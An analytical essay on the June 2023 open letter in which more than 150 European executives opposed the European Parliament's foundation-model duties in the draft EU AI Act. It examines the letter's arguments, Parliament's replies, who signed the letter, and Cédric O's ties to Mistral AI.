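# The June 2023 open letter by European executives against the draft EU AI Act

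## The draft law the executives objected to

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives of European companies, including the heads of Siemens and Renault and the chairman of Airbus, published an open letter asking the European Union to revise its draft AI Act, a law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The executives objected above all to duties that the European Parliament had approved two weeks before the letter for providers of foundation models. These models, such as the one behind a chatbot, are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks.

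### Sorting AI by use

The Commission's 2021 proposal based a company's duties on how dangerous a use of AI is, and hardly at all on the technology behind it. Lawyers call this a risk-based approach. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *European Union* (2021), summarised the scheme as three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal.

The draft's strictest rules were outright bans. The journalist David Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, gives the examples of social scoring by public authorities and systems that manipulate people subliminally. The next tier covered high-risk uses, such as biometric identification and the management of critical infrastructure. A company selling a system for one of these uses had to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, run a quality management system, and put the product through a conformity assessment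 before it went on the market. For chatbots, the only duty was to let users know that they were dealing with a machine. The Commission set no rules for other systems, such as spam filters and video games, and expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into this group, according to the announcement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*.

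The risk-based approach works as long as the maker of a system knows what it is for. The Commission's wording, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets beside Parliament's own changes, relied on a system's "intended purpose". A large language model has no such purpose, since the same model can write advertising copy, screen job applicants or summarise a medical file. Under the 2021 text, a firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool would have carried the high-risk duties despite having no control over how someone else had trained it, while the model's maker would have carried very few. Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (February 2023) that the risk-based approach as it stood was too limited for systems like ChatGPT.

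### From the Council's clauses to Parliament's vote

The governments of the member states, who sit in the Council of the EU, took up general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* records them discussing a text on it on 17 May 2022. They settled their position on 6 December, days after OpenAI released its chatbot. In the press release *Council of EU* (2022), the Council announced that some of the high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose AI built into a high-risk system. They would apply only through an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation in which the Commission would lay down the details after consulting and studying the likely impact.

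While the Council was still considering its text, the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and warned that it would cut Europe off from such systems in high-risk areas. The argument that rules for models conflict with the Act's design is therefore older than the Parliament text that the executives attacked.

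In Parliament, two rapporteurs, the members (MEPs) who lead on a bill, handled the draft: Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. They first tried to extend the existing list of high-risk systems. On 6 February 2023 they circulated a version of the high-risk annex with a new entry for AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing, as PYMNTS reported in *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Artificial intelligence*, described the entry as covering systems that generate complex text without human oversight. This would have kept the form of the 2021 scheme, but it would have classed a good deal of ordinary chatbot use as high-risk, like software for border control. Tudorache does not seem to have considered it a full answer, since he told Reuters the same month that the Act was not going to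 cover generative AI in depth.

By mid-March the rapporteurs were instead proposing separate duties for general-purpose AI. According to Meyer, their plan would have required OpenAI to submit to external audits of a model's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability, and to document the risks it could not mitigate. Their proposed definition, a system "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, reappeared almost word for word in the June text, where it defined a foundation model.

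The MEPs rushed to finish the work in eleven days in April. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee's account of those days, is based on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. On 17 April the MEPs drafting the bill published an open letter (European Parliament, 2023) that described the Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses and called for complementary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. The same day the rapporteurs proposed making companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. The conservative MEP Axel Voss also wanted to require the rights holders' permission, but his colleagues rejected this as too restrictive. Svenja Hahn, another MEP in the talks, defended the outcome as "innovation-friendly" because it did not class the models as high-risk, though people inside and outside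 Parliament had asked for that classification or a ban.

MEPs tabled more than 3,000 amendments before two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, Euronews (2023) reported. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### What Article 28b required

A new Article 28b set out the duties for foundation models. A provider would have had to meet them before putting a model on the market, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. Elsewhere in the draft, MEPs exempted many open-source AI components but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption.

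A provider's first duty was to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee. These included harm to people's health, safety and basic rights, and also to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The provider had to document any risks that remained. The provider could use only datasets under appropriate governance, which meant checking whether the sources were suitable and looking for bias.

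The provider also had to ensure that the model achieved "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The draft listed testing with independent experts as one example of a suitable method, which was a weaker requirement than the external audits in the March plan. The MEPs chose the weaker wording because third-party auditing methods for such models were still under development, as they acknowledged in a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law).

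The draft law required providers to use applicable standards to cut energy use and waste, but only once those standards existed. Providers also had to design models so that the energy and resources they consumed could be measured and logged.

A provider had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that companies building high-risk products on its model could meet their own obligations. It had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. It also needed a quality management system, though the draft allowed it to experiment with how it did this.

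Finally, the provider had to register the model in a public EU database. The entry was to describe:

- the data sources, and the computing power and time spent on training
- the model's capabilities, limits and performance on benchmarks
- the results of internal and external tests
- the risks left unmitigated, with the reason why the provider could not mitigate them

Providers of models used for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people when they were dealing with AI, train the model with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. These three duties also applied to anyone who specialised an existing foundation model into a generative system, so a European manufacturer could be subject to part of Article 28b without training a model from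 scratch.

According to a recital, the draft's requirements for foundation models "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". The recital justifies the requirements by the weak position of firms that build on a model they do not control. A company that built a model into a high-risk product still had to follow the high-risk rules for that product, and the model's provider then had to give that company documentation and technical access.

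Article 28b had no threshold and applied to models of every size, however harmless their use. The MEPs had defined "large training runs" as those needing computing power above a very high level, but did not use the definition in this article. BusinessEurope's complaint about the logic of the Act has some force on this point, since the duties depended on the kind of model rather than how it was used.

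### The fines

Parliament's draft reserved its largest fines, up to €40 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, for banned practices. Breaches of Article 28b fell in a lower band. In each band, the maximum was the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever was higher.

| Infringement | Commission, 2021 | Parliament's draft, June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €40 million or 7% |
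| Data rules for high-risk systems (Article 10) | €30 million or 6% | €20 million or 4% |
| Transparency rules for high-risk systems (Article 13) | €20 million or 4% | €20 million or 4% |
| Other duties, in Parliament's draft including Article 28b | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €5 million or 1% |

For a company with more than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine was 2% of turnover. Authorities could also issue an order or a warning, either alongside a fine or instead of one, and had to take the company's size into account.

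### How far existing models met the draft

The draft set out what providers had to do but left open how much work that would take. Much depended on words like "appropriate", which the Commission was to explain later in guidelines. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, called the obligations extremely far-reaching and complex. Researchers at Stanford University tried to measure how far providers were from meeting them and published their result the day after the vote.

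Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, extracted 22 requirements from Parliament's draft and kept the 12 that they could judge from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). They scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors first scored the providers separately, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The whole group then settled the final scores.

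No provider came near full marks. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, led with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) reported 27 points for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and the German company Aleph Alpha each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Most low marks were for copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The registration rules would have required providers to explain why they could not mitigate their remaining risks, but none of the ten did so.

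Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless judged the 12 requirements achievable. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's marks on each requirement gives 42 out of 48, and they thought many providers could reach the high 30s or 40s with plausible changes. The 42 is a little generous as evidence because it combines the marks of an open provider and a closed one, which a single company cannot simply do. Open releases did well on data and computing, where EleutherAI got 19 points out of 20, but made deployment hard to monitor. Closed releases did the reverse, with Google scoring 11 out of 12 on deployment. The group also acknowledged that the ten requirements it left out included some of the most substantive, so the scores understate the difficulty of complying with the whole list. The marking scheme was the group's own reading of a vague text. It mostly measured disclosure and cannot be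 used to calculate the cost of compliance in euros.

### Why the letter came after the vote

The vote of 14 June gave Parliament a negotiating position but did not turn its draft into law. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the minutes of the sitting, shows that Tudorache asked straight after the vote to send the file back to committee for talks with the other institutions. In these talks, known as the trilogue, negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet behind closed doors to work out a common text. Parliament and the Council must then both adopt that text, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* notes. The Commission has no vote in that final step, but it wrote the original proposal and takes part in the talks throughout.

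Parliament and the national governments in the Council, which had to agree on the Act, differed over foundation models. Parliament had put duties on the models directly into the legal text, as the Council of the EU (2023) observed in a later negotiating note, whereas the governments had deferred the detail to an implementing act and tied it to high-risk uses. The Commission's proposal had contained no such duties. By the end of June, opponents of Article 28b had little to gain from appealing to Parliament alone, because its members had just backed it by a wide margin. The governments could still refuse it, and the Commission could help to broker something lighter. Opponents had little time to persuade them, since lawmakers hoped to adopt the Act before the end of 2023, ahead of the 2024 European elections, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for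 Foundation Models*.

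## The letter's text and the answers from Parliament

The executives' letter runs to about 600 words and mentions no article of the law by number. Handelsblatt and the Financial Times published it first, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The English version, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*, and the German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, have the same list of signatories. The executives addressed the letter to the Commission, Parliament and the European Council. They presumably meant the Council of the EU, since the European Council is the summit of heads of state and government and does not negotiate laws.

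### From compliance costs to lost influence

The letter's argument starts with the scope of Article 28b. The signatories wrote that Parliament's draft would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". Whether the regulation was heavy is a matter of opinion, but the article did apply to every foundation model, however it was used. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of the letter's organisers, told Reuters that this was why they were mainly targeting Parliament's version. He said MEPs had moved "from a risk-based approach to a technology-based approach" (Mukherjee, 2023).

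Tudorache replied that the signatories had "not carefully read the text" and had reacted to the prompting of a few people with a vested interest. Whoever drafted the letter had at least understood what Article 28b covered. It is harder to know whether each signatory had read through a document of several hundred amendments, and Tudorache offered no evidence on this.

Krempl and Hahn's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* reports that the German AI Association, whose chairman and chief executive both signed the letter, had earlier accused Parliament of putting foundation models under general suspicion, as if they were high-risk applications. MEPs had expressly rejected that classification in a recital. The letter is more careful than the association had been and does not repeat the accusation.

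The signatories next claimed that companies "developing and implementing" such systems would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They gave no figures and cited no study anywhere in the letter. A cost is disproportionate only in relation to a benefit, and they estimated neither. They also did not say which liability they meant. Article 28b contained no rule on damages, and the fines for breaching it were among the lower ones in the draft.

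The claim is weakest for companies that only implement someone else's model. The European Parliament's draft put most of the duties on the model's provider. In contracts for components of high-risk systems, Article 28a also barred suppliers from enforcing unfair terms they had imposed on small companies and start-ups, including terms that passed on the suppliers' own fines.

Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI ethics, made a similar point from outside Parliament. She argued that without the rules, the full weight of compliance would also fall on developers and deployers, which was more likely to stifle innovation. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) reports her view alongside that of Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, who thought the Act was too cautious. Ringe expected start-ups to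 bear the burden, because the largest technology companies have "an armada of lawyers". If he was right, the complaint about costs applied more to a young model developer than to Siemens or Renault. Executives from both kinds of company signed the letter, which did not distinguish between them.

The signatories also warned that innovative companies could move their activities abroad and that investors could withdraw their capital from European AI. The German version calls this outcome very likely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned in May that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but had since said that it had no plans to go. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, an investor who helped organise the letter, spoke of "catastrophic implications" for competitiveness. She also said that important European talent was leaving American companies to develop technology in Europe, according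 to The Verge's *European companies claim the EU's AI Act could 'jeopardise technological sovereignty'* (2023). She meant that the law would endanger this movement, but her remark is not evidence that anyone was preparing to leave Europe.

Article 28b applied to any provider that made a model available on the European market, so a developer that moved abroad could escape its duties only by giving up its European customers. The Verge reported that the signatories feared providers would withdraw from the European market entirely. That would have been a better argument, but the letter refers to activities and capital moving abroad. Its point about investors is more plausible. A European start-up would probably sell at home first and have to comply before it had much revenue, while an American rival could grow at home before entering Europe.

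The signatories expected such departures to open "a critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States. This prediction depends on the unstated assumption that American providers would keep their best models out of Europe, or that the rules would make using them much more expensive. Otherwise, a German manufacturer could become more productive by using an American model, even if European models were scarce.

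The signatories finally extended their argument from companies to whole regions. They compared generative AI to the internet and the silicon chip, and predicted that states with the most powerful language models would have a decisive competitive advantage. They also predicted that these models would replace search engines and become people's daily assistants, and so shape culture. This cultural argument does not depend on the productivity gap, because if people get much of their information from a few models, it matters who trains them, even if every European company can buy access. But it supports having European models in general, and someone who accepts it could still think Article 28b was a reasonable condition for selling them.

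### What the signatories accepted

After these warnings, the signatories acknowledged the "undeniable need for proper regulation". They accepted a duty of care in developing models, standard labelling of AI-generated content, and safety testing before new models are released. In the English version, these are "requirements that must be enforced".

Krempl and Hahn reported on the German technology site heise that the signatories considered industry self-regulation sufficient. Neither version of the letter contains that claim, and both call for a public regulator. The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU's new AI rules* (2023) was closer to the English text, reporting that the signatories endorsed mandatory safety testing, labelling and a duty of care.

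The German version makes a weaker commitment, however. It refers to transparency in the development process instead of a duty of care. It then describes transparency, labelling and safety tests as essential aspects that "selbstverständlich geprüft werden müssen" (must of course be examined or checked). A company could accept that sentence without accepting that an authority should be able to force it to test a model. The same names appear under both versions, so it is hard to say which commitment the executives thought they were making.

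The signatories proposed that European law state only broad principles in a risk-based approach. A dedicated regulatory body of experts at EU level would put these principles into practice and keep adapting them to the technology and to concrete risks as they emerged. This procedure was to take shape "in dialogue with the economy" (*Wirtschaft* in the German, here meaning the business community). The signatories also wanted a transatlantic framework that would create a legally binding level playing field.

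The Verge described the proposed regulator as a body of experts from within the AI industry, and The Decoder's *More than 150 European companies say EU AI Act is a bad idea* (2023) called them "industry experts". The letter does not specify where the experts would come from. It gives business a part in designing the procedure, a much smaller role than staffing the regulator, but does not rule out industry appointments.

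### Enforced testing without detailed duties

One can demand enforced safety testing and still oppose detailed legal duties. Legislators often write a general duty into a law and let a specialised authority settle the details. Under this approach, the AI Act would have required providers to test new models for safety, and the regulator would have decided which tests counted. The Council had chosen something similar in December 2022, when it left the rules for general-purpose AI to an implementing act.

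One sentence of the letter fits badly with this reading. The signatories called it bureaucratic and ineffective to want "to anchor the regulation of generative AI in law" and to proceed with "a rigid compliance logic". Taken literally, the objection to anchoring regulation in law rules out the enforcement they had just asked for, because a regulator without legal powers cannot compel testing. The sentence about broad principles comes next, so they probably objected to how detailed the law was, not to having one. The careless wording may also explain why heise read the letter as a call for self-regulation.

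The scope of the testing is harder to reconcile with the rest of the letter. A safety test before release and a duty of care in model development both apply to the model itself, when nobody yet knows all its uses. Both are rules for a technology, which is what O objected to in Parliament's draft. The signatories could have argued that only the most capable or dangerous models needed such tests, which would have kept the duties in proportion to the risk, but they suggested no such threshold.

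The signatories argued for broad principles because little was known about the risks, business model and applications of generative AI. Yet they were confident that the technology would decide the standing of whole regions. MEPs had also written in a recital that it was unclear how foundation models would evolve, and they concluded that the law therefore had to clarify the legal position of the providers.

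Benifei gave the most direct answer on this point, telling CNN that Parliament would listen to all concerns but had a "firm commitment to deliver clear and enforceable rules" (Toh, *'Serious concerns': Top companies raise alarm over Europe's proposed AI law*). A regulator can revise its guidance faster than Parliament and the Council can amend a law, but until it issues that guidance, companies cannot know what compliance will cost. Broad principles were therefore a risk for executives worried about costs, who would need the regulator to be sympathetic. Benifei's description only partly fit his own draft, because Article 28b, with its "appropriate levels" of safety and predictability, was not especially clear either.

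### Whether the demands were already in the draft

Tudorache also replied that Parliament's draft already contained the letter's only concrete suggestions. In his statement to CNN, he paraphrased these as "industry-led" standard-setting, a seat for industry in the governance of AI, and light regulation that asked for transparency. The letter does not ask for industry-led standards, and it asks for much that he left out.

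| What the signatories wanted | Closest provision in Parliament's draft | Already there? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care in development, safety testing before release | Article 28b: providers reduce foreseeable risks and test the model before it goes on the market | Yes |
| Standard labelling of AI-generated content | Article 52: notice to people dealing with an AI system, visible labels on deep fakes | Partly |
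| Only broad principles, in a risk-based approach | Article 28b: some open-ended terms, but ten duties that apply whatever the use | Mostly not |
| An expert EU regulator that keeps adapting the rules | A new AI Office advises the Commission on standards and helps to review the rules for foundation models | Partly |
| Dialogue with business | Articles 40 and 41: industry and start-ups take part in work on standards and specifications | Yes |
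| A binding transatlantic framework | Recital 61d: the Commission should seek alignment with like-minded partners | No |

Tudorache was right about testing, and the letter could have acknowledged this. Article 28b required model evaluation and extensive testing during design and development, and providers had to comply before releasing a model. The draft's labelling rules went less far than the signatories wanted. Anyone who used AI to make a deep fake (defined as false but authentic-looking content showing people saying or doing things they never did, without their consent) had to label it visibly. For most other AI-generated content, the binding articles required only that people know when they were dealing with an AI system.

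His claim about industry's role is also fairly accurate. Under Article 40, authorities would presume that a foundation model complied with Article 28b if it followed harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Experts can revise a standard without reopening the law, so this route offered some of the flexibility that the signatories asked for. But "industry-led" overstates companies' role, because MEPs wanted a balanced representation of interests in the drafting and named civil society, researchers and social partners alongside companies. The Commission could also adopt its own specifications if the standardisation organisations refused a request, took too long or produced inadequate standards.

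The AI Office only loosely resembled the regulator the executives proposed. The Commission had to consult the office on standards and specifications and give reasons if it rejected the office's opinion on a specification. The office and the Commission would also have monitored whether the rules for foundation models still suited the technology. But the Commission kept the power to adopt the specifications, and providers had to keep their documentation ready for national authorities. Neither the office nor the Commission could replace the duties in Article 28b with a looser set of principles, which the executives' proposal would have allowed.

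Tudorache's claim fails on the transatlantic framework. AP's *Executives urge Europe to rethink its world-leading AI rules* (2023) summarised the demand as a need for transatlantic standards, but the signatories asked for a legally binding framework. A recital encouraging the Commission to align its specifications with partners is much weaker. In fairness to Tudorache, no EU regulation could have met the demand, because it cannot bind the United States. The signatories argued that "many major players in the US ecosystem" had made similar proposals, but this does not show that Congress supported them. Shin reported at the time that senators were still receiving briefings on AI and that legislation would come later.

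Tudorache was wrong to describe the draft as a light regime that asked for transparency and "Nothing else". Article 28b set ten duties, seven for all foundation models and three more for generative ones. Only four were about giving information: technical documentation, registration, notice to people dealing with AI, and the copyright summary. The other six, such as reducing foreseeable risks, governed how a provider built and managed its model.

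A provider could have disclosed everything about a model and still broken the law by releasing it. Tudorache's two replies also conflict. He said the draft asked only for transparency, but he also told the signatories that it already contained the safety testing they wanted.

### The Commission and DigitalEurope

Table.Media reported that the Commission, like the MEPs, had reacted angrily to the letter. On 18 June, twelve days before the letter, Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the file, had argued in a statement on AI, innovation and safety that regulation gives start-ups "the legal certainty they need to innovate". The executives held the opposite view, and Breton gave no more figures to support his position than they did for theirs. He also described the duties for tools like ChatGPT as transparency obligations, much as Tudorache later would. This description fairly reflected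 the Commission's 2021 proposal but left out most of what Parliament had just added.

Not all businesses shared the letter's tone. Earlier in June, DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include SAP and Ericsson, had called Parliament's draft "a text we can work with" while asking for improvements in some areas, according to Toh. That remark was about the whole Act, so it does not show that the association was content with Article 28b. By 23 November, DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023) listed foundation models and general-purpose AI as one of two remaining sticking points. It reported that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% for 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) came from the EU. These figures measure how far Europe was behind before any of the rules applied, so they cannot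 show what Article 28b would have cost.

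## Who signed the letter and who organised it

Tudorache's charge that a few people had steered the rest can be partly checked, because the signatures are public. The English version, headed *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, ends with a table of 163 people, all listed with a position and nearly all with an institution, so press counts of "more than 150" and "more than 160" are both right. The signatories were individuals, several of whom shared an employer, so Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, is inexact when it describes a letter signed by 150 European companies. The 147 signatories from companies and investment firms represented about 135 businesses.

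### Ninety French signatories and 59 German ones

The table below counts each person once, under the country where the first organisation next to their name has its head office. National subsidiaries count under the country where they operate, and Airbus counts as French because its headquarters are in Toulouse. Anyone who signed as the founder or co-founder of a company is in the first row, even if the company is decades old.

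| Signed as | France | Germany | Elsewhere | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder or co-founder of a company | 39 | 10 | 3 | 52 |
| Other executive, director or owner of a company | 41 | 38 | 8 | 87 |
| Investor | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Association, foundation or advisory body | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| University or research institute | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Former minister | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 59 | 14 | 163 |

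France and Germany account for 149 of the 163 signatories, or 91%. Of the other 14, four worked in Britain, three in the Netherlands, two each in Norway and the United States, and one each in Spain, Switzerland and Hong Kong. Only four signatories came from the other 25 EU member states. The signatories described themselves as stakeholders of "the European economic sector", but nobody signed for an Italian, Polish or Swedish company. A few of these placements are debatable because some start-ups have offices in two countries, but moving them would barely change the totals.

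Mukherjee described the companies as diverse and gave a Spanish, a French and a German example. They did vary by trade, and included hotel and supermarket operators, a bank, and makers of tunnelling machines, chainsaws and jigsaw puzzles. The Spanish example, the telecoms company Cellnex, was the only Spanish company on the list, and its chairwoman, Anne Bouverot, also signed for the French firm Technicolor Creative Studios.

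More than two in five of the French signatories had founded companies, mostly start-ups such as the car-sharing service BlaBlaCar and the health insurer Alan. The German signatories came mainly from established industry, often from family firms. Six of the seven people who gave "owner family" as part of their position were at German companies, and two board members of a German foundation for family businesses also signed.

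Few of the signatories built foundation models. Of the ten providers that the Stanford researchers had scored two weeks earlier, only Meta had an employee who signed. No one from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or the best-known German developer, Aleph Alpha, signed. Most of the signatories ran companies that would buy such models or build products on them, so most of the duties in Article 28b would have fallen on other companies. With no models of their own to protect, these customers may have been more disinterested than the developers, or they may have known less about the article they were objecting to. We can't tell which from the signatures alone, because none of the signatories added a reason when they signed.

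### Siemens, Renault, Airbus and Meta

Roland Busch and Jim Hagemann Snabe signed from Siemens. The table lists Busch as "Chairman & CEO" but also lists Snabe as chairman, so Busch is best described as the chief executive. Renault's chief executive, Luca de Meo, signed with his chief scientific officer, Luc Julia. The chairman of Airbus, René Obermann, signed, as did two of its board members, Catherine Guillouard and Amparo Moraleda Martinez, who both listed other companies as well. The chief executive of Airbus did not sign.

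A job title beside a signature does not show that the signatory's company had adopted the letter's position. Yann LeCun, for example, listed his post at New York University as well as his role as Meta's chief AI scientist. Mukherjee notes that LeCun's two fellow "godfathers" of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed earlier letters calling for regulation or warning of extinction. Meta and Renault did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Meta had its own interest in the matter, because Article 28b would have covered its LLaMA model.

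The three academics among the 163 signatories were Philipp Hacker, a professor of law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina; Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne; and Antonio Krüger, who ran the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Their signatures are some evidence that objections to Parliament's draft extended beyond people with a commercial interest, though they made up a small share of the total.

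### The organisers and Mistral AI

Mukherjee names Cédric O, Obermann and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the founding partner of the venture capital fund La Famiglia, as the organisers. Corporate Europe Observatory names the same three as the initiators. Neither identifies who wrote the letter, which has no byline. O used "we" when he described its aims to Reuters, so he was speaking for the group, but this does not establish that he wrote it.

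He signed as "Former Secretary of State in charge of digital, France" and left the institution field blank. He had held that office from March 2019 to May 2022, after two years as an adviser to the president and the prime minister. According to the Prairie Institute, a French AI research institute, he was also a founding member of En Marche, Emmanuel Macron's party.

By June 2023, O had a newer role at the French AI developer Mistral AI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified that he, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had founded the company on 28 April 2023, nine weeks before the letter, according to *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. O became a shareholder through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. Philippe Latombe, the member of parliament chairing a later hearing,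 set out these facts in front of O, who did not dispute them. Latombe also called O a co-founder, as O does himself, although Mensch named only Lample and Lacroix as his co-founders.

Mensch, Lample and Lacroix signed the letter as founders of Mistral, but the list of signatories did not show that one of the organisers owned part of the company. It also did not show that Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin, who signed only for their insurance business, Alan, had ties to Mistral. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reports that both joined Mistral at its launch as advisers and major shareholders alongside O. Alan also rented Mistral its office and later took a stake in the company. At least six signatories therefore had a personal interest in Mistral, and the list identified three of them.

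Samuelian-Werve's case also shows how hard it is to separate interest from conviction. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and before Mistral, he drafted a two-page proposal for a non-profit backed by the French state. He was already telling French scientists and investors that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet, and the letter makes much the same argument. He evidently believed it before he had shares whose value depended on it, although the shares gave him a reason to press it.

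O had ties to other signatories too. He had worked from 2014 to 2017 for the aerospace group Safran, whose chairman signed, and he later joined the board of the data consultancy Artefact, whose chief executive signed. These ties suggest that he recruited some signatories from among people he knew, as the organisers of most open letters do. They do not explain why the heads of Carrefour or Henkel agreed to sign. Tudorache's charge would hold only if the few had misled or pressured the other signatories, and he gave no example of either.

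### What the transparency authority allowed

In France, a public body called the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) reviews any paid private-sector work that former ministers take up within three years of leaving office. O asked it in 2022 whether he could set up a consultancy. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed this on several conditions:

- He could not work for, advise or buy into any private company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped to decide about as a minister in the previous three years.
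- He could not work for the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or lobby them, until 20 May 2025.
- He could not lobby serving ministers who had been in government with him, or former ministerial aides still in public office, for three years after they had stopped working together.

The authority barred him from holding stakes in companies he had dealt with in office. For the rest of the digital sector, it only suggested that he consult it before taking on a client or a stake. Corporate Europe Observatory is therefore wrong to write that the authority forbade him to own shares in tech companies, but it fairly summarises the other restriction, a ban on lobbying his former colleagues.

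The first condition applied to the IT group Atos, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred O from its board because his staff had given opinions on state subsidies for its quantum, 5G and cloud projects. Mistral was founded eleven months after he left office, so he could hardly have dealt with it as a minister.

The letter itself probably didn't break any of the conditions either. They concerned French ministries and former colleagues, whereas O and the others wrote publicly to EU institutions. French ministers sit in the Council, but an open letter is very different from a private approach to one of them. Private approaches to the French government might have broken the conditions.

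It is less clear whether O should have told the authority about Mistral. The 2022 ruling required him to submit any new professional activity within the three years. If Mistral was only an investment and a client of the consultancy the authority had approved, he was advised to consult the authority but did not have to. If helping to found a company was a new activity, he was required to consult it. He did consult the authority on other posts. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) deals with Artefact, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) cleared him to join the board of the digital services company Solocal, with similar limits on lobbying.

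### The criticism in the Senate

According to the Sénat's summary (2023), Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, asked the government on 20 December 2023 how a former minister with a stake in an AI company could sit on the committee that advised it on AI. She also accused him of influencing the French position on the AI Act to weaken the law, and of being the best advocate of the American giants.

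Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that the HATVP was responsible for preventing conflicts of interest among former ministers. He denied that private interests had dictated France's position and said the government had listened to all parties. The French state also had a stake in Mistral through its investment bank, Bpifrance, which had joined the company's first two funding rounds, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. Barrot could therefore have argued that the public had an interest in Mistral's success, but the stake also made the government a less convincing judge of the company's lobbying.

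Morin-Desailly then said that O had not declared Mistral to the HATVP. She said this in her closing reply, so Barrot had no chance to answer. In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, as Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported.

The case came up again in February 2026, when members of the National Assembly questioned Jean Maïa, the authority's president, about his reappointment. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Latombe described an unnamed former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions for it. He suggested that the authority had been too permissive. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and that it had recently adopted a plan to check compliance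 better. He did not say that the former minister had broken any conditions.

Corporate Europe Observatory puts O's reported gain on his Mistral shares at €23 million. It does not say whether he had sold any, so the gain may have been only on paper. The figure shows that his interest was large, but not how much he stood to gain on 30 June 2023, when the company was two months old and its value was much harder to predict. Mistral's valuation has since reached $24 billion, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

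### Whether O changed his mind

The watchdog also accuses O of a reversal. It quotes him telling a technology conference in New York in 2022 that "we need more regulation" of AI, and that he would accept this even if it meant different frameworks in the United States and the EU. It says he was still a minister at the time. That may be a mistake, since Unfinished Live's *Cédric O* described him as a former minister in its billing for a New York technology event in late September, though he may have made the remark at a different event.

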